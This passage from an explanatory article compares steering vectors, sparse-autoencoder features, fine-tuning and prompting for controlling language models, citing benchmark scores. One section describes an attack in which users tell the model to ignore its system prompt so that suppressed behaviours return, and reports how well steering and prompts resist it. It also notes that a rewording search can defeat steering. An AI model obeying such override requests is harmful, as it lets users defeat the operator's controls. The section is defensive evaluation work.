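| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.297 | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.322 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, layer 32 | 1.060 | not tested | 0.947 | 1.102 |

Trained vectors now beat the prompt in two of these three models, though only narrowly in the largest. In newer Gemma models, RePS still scored lower than prompting (1.23 compared with 1.49 at 12 billion parameters, and 1.27 compared with 1.55 at 27 billion). Fine-tuning did worse than the vectors in both of these models, with LoRA scoring below 1. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a more thorough search might have helped the fine-tuned models.

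Learning the strength still requires tuning, but at an earlier stage. Bao and colleagues had to search for the strength's initial size and learning rate, and found the result highly sensitive to both. A user does this search once per model and layer instead of once per vector, which saves a lot of work when steering hundreds of concepts but little when steering one. The search for RePS was also large, taking 72 training runs per method for the smaller Gemma models and 168 for the larger ones.

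A steering vector can score nearly as well as a prompt on the benchmark's everyday instructions and still make the model much worse at arithmetic. Bao and colleagues asked models to solve arithmetic word problems while mentioning an unrelated concept. In the Qwen model, accuracy was 97 per cent without steering and 93 per cent with a prompt that asked for the concept. The four-token edit lowered it to 79 per cent, and steering every token lowered it to 7 per cent.

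The four-token edit was also less effective in longer prompts. On arithmetic prompts of about 1,000 tokens, steering scored 0.58 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.33 for prompting, and 1.08 in the Qwen model, compared with 1.47. In a smaller AxBench set that the team used for tuning, prompts averaged 13 to 21 tokens, so the four edited tokens made up a fifth or more of the input. The high scores on short instructions may not carry over to a long document or conversation.

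Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the hidden states of some tokens strongly and barely affects others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token. Their method learns a separate strength for each token by imitating a prompted model. It did better than earlier steering methods, particularly among highly coherent answers, and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of personas.

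Steering with sparse autoencoders has also improved. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by checking which ones were active on forum posts with a given user tag, such as "baseball". Steering with the best-matching features came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but remained below prompting. Keeping only the 50 best pairs of feature and label also changed the task, and the simpler labels raised prompting's score too. Some features steer well, but a user who needs one particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

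They also tried 20 strengths and chose the best for each feature. They state that the original benchmark used one strength for all features, but Wu, Arora and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so choosing a strength for each feature probably explains little of the improvement.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a broader test, compares prompting and steering on personality, sentiment and language features, with instructions ranging from coarse to specific. Prompting did better overall and about equally well at every level of detail, while steering could match or beat it only at the coarsest level. RePS was the best steering method tested, ahead of difference in means, but it still did worse than prompting overall. A single vector may be enough to make a reply more cheerful, but specifying how it should be cheerful takes more information, which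 a prompt can supply in a few words.

### When steering is still the better choice

Prompting is the sensible default because it needs no access to the model's internals and gives a better result in most of these comparisons. When a prompt fails and a few dozen good answers are available, fine-tuning is worth trying next, though the results in the larger Gemma models show that it doesn't always beat a trained vector.

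Steering strength is a number, which helps when an experiment needs several levels of the same behaviour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses a vector that makes a model seek or avoid a relationship with the user, to study how the effects on people depend on the dose. A prompt can ask for "slightly warmer" replies, but how much warmer they become depends on the model. The steps in strength still need calibrating, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict an S-shaped response, in which equal steps in α produce unequal changes in behaviour.

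A vector also works better than a prompt when the user tries to cancel the operator's instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues used negative strengths to suppress 20 rule-based behaviours while users told the model to ignore its system prompt. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.73 with the vector and 0.28 with a system prompt forbidding the behaviour. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message lowered the score to 0.14. The attack worked better on larger models, probably because they are better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to ignore the system prompt.

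Without such an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering in every model they tested. It scored 1.26, compared with 1.03 for steering, in the same Gemma model on a different set of concepts. Bao and colleagues found that steering every token best resisted users' attempts to stop the model from mentioning a concept, but it also lowered benchmark scores the most. Le and Le's rewording search could defeat steering too, so steering's advantage over prompts doesn't make it secure.

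In research, the direction itself may be the subject of study. A prompt can make a model talk about baseball, but testing whether a particular feature does so requires steering. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend steering mainly for this purpose. They describe it as a form of controlled damage, which makes it less useful in production, but a researcher can accept some damage to the text if the steered answers show what the feature does.
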